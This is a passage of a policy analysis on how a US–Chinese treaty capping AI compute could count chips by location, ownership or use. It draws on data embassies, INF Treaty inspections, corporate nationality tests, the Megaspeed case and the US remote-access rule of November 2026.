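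China could not use the Gulf in the same way, since the UAE has agreed to cut AI ties with it. Chinese companies would have to find other hosts, and Washington can influence which hosts get the world's best chips as long as American firms design most of them. A location rule that left host countries uncapped would therefore favour the United States, as Chinese negotiators would presumably see quickly.

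The hosts would benefit as well. Uncapped territory would attract compute much as low taxes attract companies, and each host could ask for money, technology or political favours in return. Joining the treaty later would require the UAE to give up that advantage. The main practical obstacles slowing the movement of compute would be electricity supply and the risk of war, but the treaty's drafters could control neither.

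One remedy is to give every host country a cap, as the United States briefly did with the per-country chip quotas in its AI Diffusion Rule. Another is to keep chips out of countries that have not joined the agreement.

### Responsibility in the MIRI draft

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the risks of superhuman AI, would make each party responsible for all chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" that exceed 16 H100 equivalents (H100e). Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party must gather these clusters into declared facilities and send a register of them to a joint technical body. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them, and the party must update it at least every 90 days. Anyone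 who wants to move chips, at home or across a border, needs the technical body's approval, and the party must give 14 days' notice.

If the UAE joined, it would have to declare Stargate UAE, whoever owned the chips. This is close to a location rule, but the word "jurisdiction" is ambiguous. The United States has a form of jurisdiction over Oracle wherever Oracle operates, and the draft's opening article refers to "borders and jurisdictions", as though they could differ. Both governments might therefore declare the same cluster. This is harmless in a register, where two independent declarations would even be a useful check, but under national caps the cluster would count twice. The ambiguity is acceptable in the draft because it sets no national ceilings. A cap would need the narrower word "territory" or a clause deciding which country counts the cluster.

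The draft is much stricter towards states that don't join. Its parties would by default deny any sale or transfer of AI chips to a non-party state or an entity outside a party state. Read literally, this would stop an American company from shipping chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi unless the UAE joined. Customers in non-party states could still rent chips inside party states, where inspectors would monitor the work, although Scher and colleagues add that the parties could ban these rentals too.

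Such a rule would close the Gulf loophole for new chips and give host countries a reason to join, since they could legally get new chips only as members. It would do little about chips already there, and Stargate's first buildings alone could hold 160,000 H100e before any treaty takes effect. It also requires the exporting states to keep the policy for years, and in July 2026 the United States moved in the opposite direction.

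### Data embassies

Counting by location assumes that each data center is subject to the law of the country where it is located, but some governments have begun to make exceptions. One such exception is a data embassy, which is a data center, or part of one, that the host country agrees to treat as subject to another state's law.

Estonia set up the first data embassy. It depends heavily on digital records and worried that an invasion or a cyberattack could destroy them, so in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its essential state databases in a Luxembourg government data center. The agreement borrows from diplomatic law by making the Estonian premises inviolable. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, and they may not search or seize the equipment. The servers hold backups of records such as the land and population registers, and they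 provide very little compute compared with an AI cluster.

Saudi Arabia has proposed to do this commercially and on a far larger scale. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025, with three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would serve a foreign government alone, under that state's law and a treaty with the kingdom.
- An extended hub would have a company as its operator, again under the foreign state's law and with the agreement of both governments.
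- In a virtual hub, an ordinary provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data, and the law of a designated foreign state would apply to that data.

Neither arrangement transfers territory, so Luxembourg's land remains its own, just as the land under an ordinary embassy belongs to the host country. If a treaty counted compute "on the territory" of each state, an American hub near Riyadh would count as Saudi. This would be the location rule's least convincing result, because the hub would have US law, US companies and a guarantee against Saudi entry, yet none of its compute would count toward the US cap. If the treaty used "jurisdiction" instead, the hub might count as American, or each government might say it counted toward the other's cap.

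The simplest fix, again an inference, is a clause that counts a data embassy toward the guest state's cap whenever the host has given up its right to enter. The guest then has much of the physical control that made the territorial argument persuasive. This clause would work well for private hubs but not for virtual hubs, because a single virtual-hub rack could serve customers from several designated states at once and the operator could reassign it within minutes. Dividing that rack's compute by customer would amount to a use rule rather than counting by location.

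Data embassies complicate inspection too. An inspector counting chips in Estonia's part of the Luxembourg data center would need Estonia's consent to enter as well as Luxembourg's cooperation.

### Checking chips on third-country soil

Counting chips by territory requires knowing where they are, and the public evidence is poorer for location than for ownership. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to an owning company, but had matched only 15% to specific buildings. This gap overstates the difficulty of locating chips, because Epoch AI searched only for very large sites, and governments also have spies, tax records and customs officers. Customs data can show which country received a chip even when its address isn't publicly known.

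A registry listing each chip's serial number and site, filled in by the owner or the host, would supply the starting figures. The treaty body could compare it with the manufacturers' sales records and look for chips that were sold but appear in no national register. This is easier for AI chips than for most goods because so few companies make them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to confirm that registered chips are at their registered locations. The low-technology method is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unseen. This could start immediately, but it requires access to the building.

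In the other method, the chip or a small processor beside it answers signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so they can't make the chip seem closer than it is.

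The method's weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracts the key can put it in another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect chips to need better protection against tampering before rival states could rely on the method. It is also too coarse for some borders. Bahrain lies about 25 kilometres from the Saudi coast, so a 200-kilometre circle could not show which of the two countries should count the chip. This imprecision matters more for a rule that counts chips by location than for a rule that depended only on whether chips had reached China.

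Satellites help find undeclared data centers, mainly because large ones need conspicuous cooling equipment. Plans to protect Emirati facilities from missiles by putting them underground or inside mountains would make them harder to spot. The facilities would still have to release their heat somewhere, and the host country's electricity company would know how much power they drew. Meter readings would give inspectors a rough upper limit on the number of chips. For example, a site that drew 20 MW could not be running 160,000 H100e of present-day hardware.

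All these checks work better with the host country's help, and inspection is impossible without it. Under the general law of treaties, two states cannot impose obligations on a third without its consent, so a US–Chinese treaty could not by itself give inspectors the right to enter a data center in Abu Dhabi.

### The INF Treaty's inspections in Western Europe

The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had bases for them and were "basing countries" under the treaty, but were not parties to it. East Germany and Czechoslovakia were in the same position on the Soviet side.

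The solution was for the host countries to consent as well. Three days after the treaty's signing, the five Western hosts signed an agreement with the United States accepting Soviet inspections on their territory, and each exchanged notes with Moscow. Soviet officers could then visit American bases such as Greenham Common in England, with American escorts.

For short-notice visits, the inspecting side announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but did not name the site until 4 to 24 hours after its team landed. The other side then had nine hours to bring the team there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year at first, later 15 and finally 10, with no more than half of a year's visits in any one basing country. That last limit kept any one host from bearing most of the burden, and the UAE might ask for something similar.

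In a Gulf version, Chinese inspectors would visit Stargate UAE under a US–Chinese treaty, with an Emirati agreement to admit them and American escorts. This would be harder than inspection under the INF Treaty for at least two reasons. The INF Treaty banned the missiles it covered, so finding one proved a violation, whereas a cap would allow some chips and inspectors would need a complete count. The site is also beside an air base that American forces use, and OpenAI may keep its most valuable models there. Inspectors could count chips without touching the software, but the American and Emirati governments would worry about what else they might see or leave behind.

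Another INF practice could make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues recount that inspectors at certain missile factories stayed at the perimeter, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile. After one full count inside a data center, inspectors at the gate could check that no chips entered or left without a declaration. Because chips are much smaller than missiles, inspectors would have to examine far more traffic.

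Taiwan also offers a precedent for hosts that will not or cannot sign the main treaty. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories, and it could work for a Gulf host too.

The INF Treaty is a precedent for inspecting weapons where they are located, but it counted them by owner. Its data exchange listed 101 deployed cruise missiles at Greenham Common, all of them American although they were on British soil. The allies' own missiles stayed out of the treaty after a long dispute. Under the same principle, inspectors would visit clusters in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, but each cluster would be attributed to its owner's home state. Amazon's and Microsoft's chips would count as American,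 while those owned by G42 and Humain would count as Emirati and Saudi and fall outside both caps.

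## Counting by ownership: parent companies, shareholders and shells

A treaty that counts compute by owner needs a test of corporate nationality. Amazon and Microsoft are clearly American, but many other owners of AI chips are local subsidiaries, joint ventures or companies whose shareholders are hard to trace. There are at least five tests to choose from.

### Five tests of nationality

The simplest test is the place of incorporation, the country under whose law a company is registered. Anyone can look it up, but the company may operate mostly elsewhere. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, runs its business from Hangzhou, but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. If a cap depended on the parent's place of incorporation, Alibaba's data centers would count toward the Cayman Islands' total.

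Under the headquarters test, a company belongs to the country from which its senior managers run it. The ultimate-parent test applies the same rule to the company at the top of the ownership chain, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba counts as Chinese. The majority-ownership test depends on who holds more than half of the shares or votes.

Effective control depends on who can make the important decisions. That power often comes from shares, but it can also come from a management contract or the right to appoint directors. A parent company can also lose control of a subsidiary it still owns. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia and put a trustee in charge of almost all its shares, which left its Chinese parent and sole owner, Wingtech, unable to direct the company.

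The next table applies the tests to the example cluster. It assumes that a joint venture registered and managed in the host state owns the chips, and that the American company holds 60% of the venture's shares and appoints its managers.

| Test | Deciding fact | State that counts the 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Where the joint venture is registered | Host state |
| Headquarters | Where its managers work | Host state |
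| Ultimate parent | Where the top company has its headquarters | United States |
| Majority ownership | Who holds over half the shares | United States |
| Effective control | Who appoints the managers | United States |

Companies often own chips through local subsidiaries, so an ownership rule that assigned chips to the subsidiary's country would give much the same totals as the location rule. The rule would have to assign them based on who owns the subsidiary.

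### The Barcelona Traction judgment

The best-known judgment on corporate nationality still favours the place of incorporation. Barcelona Traction, Light and Power supplied electricity in Catalonia, but its founders had registered it in Toronto in 1911. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium, which said Belgians held about 88% of the shares, sued Spain at the International Court of Justice over the shareholders' losses.

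In 1970 the Court decided by fifteen votes to one that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. It held that, under the traditional rule, the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law the company was formed and where it has its registered office. That state was Canada, where Barcelona Traction also kept its accounts and share register. The Court feared that protection by the shareholders' states would lead to competing claims, since the shares of international companies are widely scattered and often change hands.

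That worry applies to compute caps too, because a count based on shareholdings could change with every trade. But the judgment is a weak guide to which country a cluster should count toward. It settled which government may make a claim on a company's behalf, and a government can have that right without any say over what the company's machines do. The Court also accepted that judges may look behind a company's legal form to prevent fraud. The parties to a treaty can also write their own definition.

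### Headquarters and ultimate parents in US export law

Since November 17, 2023, US export law has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, wherever the company itself is located. The same applies to Macau and to other countries under a US arms embargo.

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into a new worldwide licensing system, and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it still applies to Chinese companies abroad. The guidance also allows genuine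 data center operators who otherwise comply with the rules to keep using the chips they have until further notice.

An American parent can have the opposite effect. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Two neighbouring data centers in Malaysia can therefore face different rules if they have different owners.

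A cap could use the same test. It would work well for ordinary subsidiaries, which appear in their parents' accounts, but less well for companies with several large investors. The May guidance gives no percentage at which a shareholder counts as a parent.

### The 50% Affiliates Rule

BIS did set a percentage in a rule about the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies and people who may not receive specified US technology without a licence. For years the restrictions applied only to the names on the list, so a listed company could trade through a subsidiary with another name. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended them to any company in which listed entities own at least 50%, "directly or indirectly, individually or in the aggregate", in the words of a later notice (Federal Register, 2025).

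If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, the holdings add up to 55% and the rule covers the firm. It also works down a chain. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C. The listed company's economic share of C is only a quarter:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The rule still covers C because B is under restrictions and owns half of it. Adding another half-owned company to the chain would reduce the listed company's economic share to 12.5%, but the restrictions would still apply. If C owned 100,000 H100e, a cap that allocated compute in proportion to shareholding would attribute 25,000 to the listed company's home state, while a cap that copied the Affiliates Rule would attribute all 100,000.

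China's commerce ministry condemned the rule. On October 9, 2025 it announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Many observers saw these controls as partly a reply to the Affiliates Rule. The controls also used the same 50% threshold, as the ministry would in principle refuse licences for companies on its control lists and for subsidiaries in which they held at least that share. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After he met President Xi in South Korea on October 30, each government suspended its measures for a year.

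The Affiliates Rule would have returned automatically in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the wider trade truce. China also extended two suspensions of its own by two months. One covers export controls on 16 US entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and the other covers measures against 11 entities on its unreliable entity list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Both the export controls and the list measures date from April 2025, before the Affiliates Rule existed.

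In early December 2026 the rule was therefore still on hold. The two governments that would have to agree on a cap had used an ownership test as a bargaining chip for concessions on tariffs and minerals. If a cap relied on a test in either country's domestic law, that country could change both national totals by publishing a notice. The treaty would need its own definition of ownership, with a threshold that neither side could change alone.

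### Joint ventures: by control or by share

Another drawback of a threshold is that a small sale can have a very large effect on the count. Suppose the American company in the example cluster sells 11% of the joint venture to the local investors but keeps the contract to manage it. The table shows how many H100e would count toward the US cap before the sale, after it, and after a later sale of most of the company's remaining stake.

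| American stake | Majority ownership | By share | Effective control |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 100,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| 49% | 0 | 49,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Under a majority-ownership rule, selling 11% of the shares removes the whole cluster from the US total. Companies choose their stakes with such limits in mind. A 2024 US law treats an app as under foreign-adversary control if a company from China or another named country owns at least 20% of it. When TikTok's American business moved into a joint venture in January 2026, its Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept 19.9%.

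Counting by share avoids this sudden jump. The same sale moves 11,000 H100e, in proportion to the stake sold. However, this method attributes compute to investors who cannot use it. A shareholder with 10% of a cluster normally gets 10% of the profits but no right to run a training job on a tenth of the chips.

A rule that traces ownership would also have to define where the chain ends. Microsoft and Amazon have shareholders around the world, including foreign governments' pension and investment funds. If such funds held just 1% of every company behind the 15.6 million H100e in the American ownership total, counting through to the final investor would take 156,000 H100e off that total, more than the example cluster contains. A treaty could avoid this by treating a company with widely traded shares as the end of the chain.

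Companies face the same choice when they report greenhouse gas emissions. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard, a company that owns 60% of a power station may report 60% of the station's emissions, or all of them if it controls the station. The company must use the same method throughout its operations. A compute treaty would need that consistency even more, because two parties using different methods could both count the same cluster or both leave it out.

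Effective control seems the better basis for a cap, though this is an inference from the fact that the controlling company decides who gets the chips. It is harder to apply than counting by share, which needs only the list of shareholders. Inspectors would need to read shareholder agreements and management contracts that companies keep secret, and they would often disagree about how much control a veto or a board seat gives.

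### Foreign investors in American compute

The choice also matters inside the United States, where foreign states own part of the AI industry. An example is MGX, an Emirati investment firm founded in 2024 by the state fund Mubadala and G42, and chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and was one of four initial investors in Stargate, the American data center programme, along with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In October 2025 MGX and partners including BlackRock and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Aligned's campuses, most of them in the United States, had more than 5 GW of existing and planned capacity.

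Aligned is mainly a landlord, and its tenants bring their own servers. The purchase therefore adds nothing to the UAE's count if the treaty goes by who owns the chips, but if it goes by who owns the building, 5 GW could add about 4 million H100e, at 800 per megawatt. The effect of a stake in an AI laboratory similarly depends on whether the laboratory owns its chips. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so its shareholders own few chips even indirectly. xAI owned about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so each 1% of its shares corresponded to 5,500 H100e.

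Suppose MGX bought 20% of a 1 GW campus in Texas, chips included. Counting by control would still treat the whole campus as American. If compute were counted by ownership share, 160,000 of the campus's 800,000 H100e would become Emirati and fall outside both caps, even though the chips would still be in Texas, where the US government could requisition them in an emergency. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to refuse counting by share for any compute on American soil.

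The definition of control in US investment law would avoid this result. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, treats an investor as having control if it has the power to decide important matters, even if it never uses that power. A 20% stake with no special rights would seldom meet that test.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

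All the tests are hard to apply when a company's real owner is in doubt. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It was formerly a subsidiary of a games company in Shenzhen. In March 2023 it changed its name and a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, became its owner, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026).

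Huang owned Megaspeed on paper for eight months. In November 2023 her firm transferred Megaspeed's 10 million shares to Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded the month before, and she stepped down as managing director. According to AsiaOne's *Owner of Megaspeed* (2026), Swiftdata's registered address belongs to an interior design firm whose co-founder says he has never heard of Swiftdata. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

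Megaspeed in turn owns all of Speedmatrix, its Malaysian unit. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited in Tan's *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). It also leased 18 MW from another operator, DayOne, according to Bloomberg's sources cited in Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). That would be enough for about 13,000 H100s.

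Alibaba's known link to Megaspeed is a contract. Its Singapore subsidiary Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and prepaid up to nearly $474 million that June, according to company records described in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit for rented computing power. Such deposits are standard for young cloud companies, which want a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment.

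Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as security for the money. A creditor can normally take such shares if the other side defaults, so a default could have made Speedmatrix a Chinese-owned company while its servers kept running in Johor.

The US government suspects that Megaspeed helped move restricted chips to China, but it has not published a finding that this happened. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 into "potential export control violations", and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. They announced no charges against the company. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

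On November 23 the Commerce Department put seven companies on the Entity List: Megaspeed, its units in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, its owner Swiftdata, a Malaysian company called MSFusion, and Apex. The department cited a significant risk that they were, or could become, involved in diverting chips. A listing is a judgement about risk and does not require proof of a violation in court. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to fight the decision. The American and Singaporean investigations were still under way, as Liang reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

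Within a day, Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise every data center operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. DayOne started telling its lenders on November 24 that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix.

It is unclear who controlled Megaspeed after the share transfer. Huang left the management in November 2023, according to the filings and press reports, but the two US departments say their agents interviewed her as the company's chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left on August 30, 2025. The Singapore authorities have investigated her as the company's chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder, according to iNews24's summary of an Associated Press report.

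An official assigning Speedmatrix's chips to a country would therefore get different answers from different tests, and the evidence is much better for some tests than for others. The table assumes that Speedmatrix owned the chips it ran.

| Test | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Malaysia | Malaysian government statement |
| Ultimate parent | Singapore, if nobody controls Swiftdata from elsewhere | Company filings |
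| Effective control | Possibly China, if Huang stayed in charge | Investigators' view, without a court finding |
| Use | China, for chips run for Alibaba | Press report |

Even the first row has caused confusion. Malaysiakini describes Speedmatrix as a Singapore-registered company, and the Malaysian government pointed out that one of the firms the US listed under Malaysia is Indonesian.

### What owners would have to disclose

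A company can transfer 100,000 H100e to another owner by signing a few documents, whereas moving them to another country requires a new building there with well over 100 MW of power. A government close to its cap could encourage its companies to sell clusters to friendly shells before the annual count and then rent the capacity back. The national total would fall by the full size of each cluster, even though the companies' engineers would still be using the same machines.

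To detect such sales, the treaty body would need more than the name of the legal owner. This list is an inference from the cases above. For each cluster, the parties would have to declare:

- the owner of the chips, separately from the owner of the building and the operator;
- every company further up the chain, with its share of the capital and votes, until the chain reaches a state, a living person or a company with widely traded shares;
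- contracts that give control without a majority, such as management agreements and rights to appoint directors;
- loans and large advance payments, with any chips or shares that serve as collateral.

Governments already collect some ownership information. Singapore requires most companies to report anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes or has significant control, though only public authorities can see the register. The United States collects less about its own companies than it had planned, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted businesses formed in the country from reporting their real owners. Each side would have to open such records to the other, or at least to inspectors both trusted.

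Disclosure would still come too late if a sale took effect immediately and investigators needed two years to find the buyer's real owner. The treaty could put the burden on the seller by continuing to count a cluster toward the seller's cap until the treaty body confirmed that the buyer was independent and that the seller had not kept control through a lease or a loan.

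## Counting by use: Chinese firms renting compute in Southeast Asia

Since November 2023 a Chinese company has needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips, even for a data center abroad. Until November 2026 it could rent the same chips from a foreign owner without a licence, and several of China's largest technology companies did. Compute they rent abroad from foreign owners counts toward China's total only under the use rule. Estimates of the total range from King's 670,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's 1.03 million, but some details of a few deals are known.

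### The deals

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and drug research, uses about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal traced their route in November 2025. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat then made the chips, which never went to China, available to INF Tech.

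ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, rents much more compute in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. One of its providers there is Oracle, which does not publish the size of ByteDance's share. Another is Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Aolani planned to install about 36,000 B200 chips for ByteDance.

Alibaba has trained its language models in Southeast Asia, according to the Financial Times, and some of its capacity came from Megaspeed. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, instead agreed to pay about $1.2 billion over three years to rent 15,000 B200 chips in Osaka, Japan. The chips belong to the Japanese provider Datasection.

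| Tenant | Provider | Country | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| INF Tech | Indosat | Indonesia | 2,304 | 5,800 |
| Tencent | Datasection | Japan | 15,000 | 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 82,000 |

The conversion to H100 equivalents (H100e) uses Nvidia's rated speeds. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and the version in INF Tech's racks does about 2.5 times as many. The three deals total about 122,000 H100e, under a fifth of King's estimate. Oracle's cluster for ByteDance is probably a large part of the rest.

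Tencent's price works out to about $3.04 per chip-hour, or $1.34 per H100e-hour. This is within the range SemiAnalysis gives for ordinary rentals, so Tencent does not seem to have paid much extra for being Chinese.

### Why the rentals were legal

US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who logs in to a server in Johor moves none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security found in a January 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network falls outside the export rules. It confirmed the opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Sellers could ship the chips themselves to Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan without a licence as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent company.

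In May 2025, however, the Bureau warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training stayed legal on the usual reading. The government may now view earlier deployments that served Chinese companies more harshly, since Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule contains "contestable assertions" about their legal status.

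### A sum over contracts

The simplest version of the use rule takes a snapshot: on December 31, say, each cluster counts against the home states of the companies then renting it. A tenant could defeat this by ending its contract on December 30 and signing a new one on January 2. It is safer to average over the year. A state's total is then the chips that its companies own and use themselves, plus:

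*U* = Σ (H100e reserved × days reserved ÷ 365), summed over every contract held by a tenant from that state.

In the example cluster, all of the Chinese firm's 50,000 H100e count toward China's total if the contract covers the whole year. If the contract starts on July 1, the firm has the capacity for 184 days, so China's total rises by about 25,200 H100e.

Nobody was renting those chips in the first half of the year. If the treaty assigned idle capacity to no one, an owner could keep a large stock of unrented chips outside every cap. Counting idle chips against the owner's home state would be better, because the owner can use them at any time. In the example, this would add the other 24,800 to the American total. Chips that a tenant has reserved count whether or not the tenant uses them, just as chips at home do under a cap in H100e.

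A yearly average does not reflect how much compute a company rents at one time. A company that rents 200,000 H100e for three months adds the same 50,000 to its country's total as one that rents 50,000 for a year. Both can do the same number of operations, so they might train equally large models, but the first company finishes nine months earlier. If the parties cared about the speed of a race as well as its size, they would need a second limit on how much compute a state's companies could rent at one time.

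### Renters, customers and end users

So far "use" has meant renting chips, but a company can also use a data center by buying answers from a model that someone else runs there. That company may in turn serve millions of people who type questions into an app. A country's total depends heavily on how far down this chain the treaty counts use.

Take the four American AI developers for which Epoch AI published estimates. Together they used about 5.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of this compute answered users' requests and that 80% of those requests came from outside the United States. Counting by end user would remove 2.2 million H100e from the American total:

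5.5 million × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.2 million.

That is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute Chinese firms rent abroad. Hardly any of it would move to China's total, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Most would go to India, Brazil, Europe and other places without a cap.

Chinese companies could use the same argument. TikTok has over a billion users outside China, so ByteDance could attribute much of a Johor cluster's compute to users in Indonesia. Both governments would have an incentive to serve as many foreign users as possible, or to claim that they did, while their companies kept control of the models.

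Buying answers is a harder case, because a developer can train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This could transfer a good deal of capability, but answering that many questions takes so little compute that it would barely change a national total in H100e. Distillation therefore needs a different remedy.

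A count based on use should probably attribute compute to the company that decides which program the chips run. Unlike a customer that only buys a model's answers, that company can switch the chips from answering questions to training a new model without asking anyone. This is an inference, as no published proposal defines use for a national cap.

Intermediaries complicate even this definition. Tencent's agreement reportedly went through a third company in Tokyo, and a company that rents chips can rent them out again. If the treaty counted only the first contract, Tencent's cluster could be counted toward Japan's cap just because the reseller was Japanese. The treaty would have to assign the chips to the last company in the chain of contracts, the one that chooses what they run.

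### The American rule of November 2026

The United States recently wrote a legal definition of large-scale Chinese use in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It issued the text on November 16, 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments, and the rule came into force on November 19. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, though the Bureau published it.

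A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data center outside the United States if it knows that the site will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide each application on its merits. If a data center starts serving such customers only after it has received its chips, its owner or operator must get the licence.

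**The threshold.** Significant means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has about 15,832, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

It takes fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Each of INF Tech's Blackwell chips has a TPP of about 40,000, so a provider could rent four 72-chip racks to Chinese customers and stay just below the threshold, but a fifth would exceed it. INF Tech's 32 racks have a combined TPP of about 92 million, or 7.7 times the threshold. Tencent's cluster in Osaka is about 45 times the threshold, and the one Aolani planned for ByteDance would be more than 100 times, so the threshold would cover every deal in the table.

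A provider might try to split a large customer's computing among several buildings, so the rule counts as one system any data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Small unlinked sites remain outside the rule. If each of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects rented 758 H100s to Chinese customers and none were linked, the total would be about 89,000 H100e, or 9% of ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access. Those scattered chips would be a poor substitute for one large cluster, because training a leading model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

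A national cap would need this clause less, because it adds up all of a state's rentals whether they are in one building or fifty. The treaty could still use 12 million TPP as a reporting threshold, provided that the threshold applied to each tenant's total across all providers. Otherwise a company could rent 700 H100s from each of a hundred cloud providers and report nothing.

The rule applies the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests to the tenant. It also covers indirect access, including access through resellers like the one in Tencent's deal. The headquarters test is weaker against companies that move. Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese founders started in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If headquarters were the only test, such a move would remove the company's rentals from China's total even if many of its engineers stayed in China. The American rule also calls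 for data centers to examine direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, and a treaty would need to do the same.

**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. The Bureau's reason is that they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main product is a recommendation feed.

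Copying the exemption for recommender systems into a cap would be a mistake. The chips that choose videos can train a language model the next day, so inspectors would have to monitor what each customer was running. Counting reservations is attractive partly because it avoids that monitoring. The exemption would also remove a large and unknown part of the American total, because Meta and Google run recommender systems on a huge scale.

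Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to keep doing so. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The stated penalty affects only future chip purchases, so a provider that expects to need no more chips may finish its contract without a licence. Most will probably not take that risk, because their hardware will be out of date in a few years.

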